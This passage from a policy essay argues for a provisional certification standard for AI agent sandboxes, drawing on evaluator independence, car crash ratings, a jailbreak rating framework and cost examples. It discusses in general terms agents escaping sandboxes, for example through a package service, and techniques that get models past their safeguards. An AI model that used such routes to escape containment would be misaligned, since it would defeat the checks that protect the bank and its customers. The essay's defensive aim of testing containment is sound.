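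Formal access may also be less useful if employees are afraid to talk. This autumn OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says it remains committed to embedding assessors. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties, which would make any evaluator's job harder whichever account is right.

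The evaluators' methods also matter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, distinguishes between confirming a developer's own assessment and applying different methods to the same claim. In July, an evaluator who only confirmed OpenAI's assessment might have agreed that the package service was the only route out of the sandbox, while one using different methods might have attacked the service. A containment standard should require such attacks, because the supplier's own reasoning may rest on a false assumption.

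Pooled funding could deal with some of the conflicts. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, citing the collapse of the energy company Enron as a warning about auditors who depend on their clients. In the bank's case, the supplier could pay its fee to the fund, which would choose the laboratory. Brundage and colleagues would add an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the body that inspects US accounting firms. It would have government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

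This combination looks better than any one of the four routes alone. Suppliers would contribute code and test tools, a public body would approve the method, and accredited laboratories would attack the sandbox. Law or public procurement would give suppliers a reason to take part. The public body would also have to prevent a small group from controlling the market for assessments, a risk that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, raised when he welcomed embedded evaluators.

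### Four premises for a standard now

The case for setting a standard now can be written as four premises:

1. Buyers can't compare the boundaries that suppliers offer.
2. A common measure would let them.
3. Laboratories can already produce a useful measure.
4. The benefit of having that measure soon exceeds the harm its errors would cause.

A critic could object to the first premise because a large bank can hire its own testers, but private testing wastes evidence. Suppose 50 banks use identical sandboxes and each commissions 300 independent attack runs. If no attack succeeds, each bank can put an upper bound of about one in 100 on the breach rate. If the banks pooled all 15,000 runs, the upper bound would be one in 5,000. A common test method would let them combine their results, which would also benefit banks too small to hire testers.

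The second premise has support from car safety. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* cites Euro NCAP, which has published standard crash ratings since 1997. Its tests are voluntary, but manufacturers take part because good ratings are valuable to them.

Cars also illustrate the best objection, that suppliers will optimise for the test. In 2012 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began crashing the driver's-side front corner of cars into a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened their designs. In 2016 the institute tried the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had done well on the driver's side, and only one would have earned a good rating. Agent suppliers could likewise block every attack in a published test set and remain vulnerable to similar ones.

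In response, the institute began rating the passenger side too. A containment laboratory could go further by keeping some attacks secret, changing them for each assessment and reporting how its results on new attacks compare with those on old ones. Suppliers would still optimise for the assessment, but more of their effort would go into general protection. Secret attacks make it harder for a second laboratory to check the first one's results, so accredited laboratories would have to share the attacks under restrictions.

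### Whether a useful measure is possible

The main objection to the third premise is that a certificate could give false assurance. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to make test results informative outside the settings that produced them. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that results vary more as testing moves from a model to a whole system and then to several agents. A containment test usually involves all three. If laboratories can't say what a clean result means, a certificate based on it could make the bank less careful without making it safer.

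That objection is strong against a single score for overall containment but weaker against narrower measurements. Without predicting how a model will behave, a laboratory can already check which addresses a sandbox can reach, whether the repository token is present, how quickly staff notice a planted breach and how long they take to stop the agents. Resistance to the most capable agents is much harder to measure, so the first standard could require suppliers to report attacks by these agents without setting a pass mark.

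Two related efforts suggest that competitors can at least agree on how to report safety evidence. The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a Jailbreak Rating Framework, a common scale for techniques that get a model past its safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four ratings, each from zero to three:

| Rating | What a zero means | What a three means |
|---|---|---|
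| Capability gain | An attacker could already do as much with existing tools | The model performs about as well as one without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The technique works for one action or target | It works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Skilled people have to guide it | A novice can use it to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up |

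The framework combines the ratings into a grade from low to critical. Its baseline changes over time, because what counts as a gain depends on the tools attackers already have. A rating of zero in 2026 may therefore mean something different from a zero in 2028. A containment standard likewise needs to record the test date and the attackers' abilities, because "withstood expert attack" means little without them.

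However, the framework is only limited evidence of feasibility. It rates attacks on models rather than the strength of a boundary, and its authors advise against relying on it during the comment period, which ends on 21 December. Laboratories would also have to show that different people give the same jailbreak similar ratings.

The second effort comes from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks, including how often a safeguard blocks harmless requests. A containment standard should include a similar measure, because a sandbox that blocks everything is secure but the bank's agents couldn't do any work in it. A supplier should report how many ordinary coding tasks its agents complete under the certified policy.

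GovAI also outlines how results could be combined into "safeguard levels" for judging protection against different kinds of attacker. These levels resemble a containment certificate that names the strongest agent the laboratory used. But GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations mostly cover safeguards in the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. Containment depends heavily on both, so GovAI's work supports common reporting more than a common pass mark.

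### What an early mistake could cost

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, because a certificate can change how buyers behave. Suppose 100 banks each choose between one sandbox with a 1 per cent chance of a serious breach in a year and another with a 5 per cent chance. If they choose at random, they can expect three breaches between them. If a standard leads 80 of them to the better sandbox, they can expect

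80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.05 = 1.8

But suppose the banks also respond to the certificate by giving their agents access to twice as many records, so that each breach does twice the harm. The total harm then equals that of 3.6 original breaches, which is more than with no standard. In this example the standard reduces harm only if the damage from each breach grows by less than about two-thirds. The banks might accept somewhat more harm in return for the extra work their agents do, but they should make that choice knowingly.

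A certificate can discourage such overconfidence by stating how much authority the agent may have. If the certificate covers only proposing code and the bank lets the agent deploy it, the certificate no longer applies.

A standard could also lock in one supplier's design. If it required a separate networking chip that watches each agent, NVIDIA could meet it with Sentry, while a supplier with an equally good alternative might fail. The standard should instead specify the effect and let suppliers compete on how to achieve it. For example, it could require the system to stop all outgoing traffic within a stated time of a forbidden connection, even if the agent controls its own operating system. The time limit could still favour one company, so rival chip makers and cloud providers need a say in choosing it.

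The cost of certification might shut out smaller firms. A $500,000 evaluation adds $500 per customer for a supplier with 1,000 customers, but $50,000 for one with ten. If a small firm could reuse the evidence for a certified runtime, it would pay only for tests of what it had added. Until laboratories can combine evidence about separate components in this way, a public fund could pay for some tests, and small suppliers could publish their own results if the standard required them to label those results clearly as unverified.

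Buyers are choosing sandboxes now, and suppliers will keep making vague claims until a standard exists. Critics who accept these remedies may still prefer to wait for better science, but waiting also lets a de facto standard develop around whichever product spreads fastest, which is another way to lock in one supplier's design.

A provisional standard with an expiry date would limit the harm from mistakes. Its first version could last 12 months and cover the form of the claim, the configuration record, the network checks and the planted-fault drills. Before renewing it, the public body would compare the results with reported breaches, and would drop or repair any test that certified sandboxes had passed shortly before failing. Provisional rules tend to stay in force after they are no longer useful once contracts and insurance policies refer to them. Each certificate should therefore have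 its own end date, so that it lapses even if the committee never writes a replacement.
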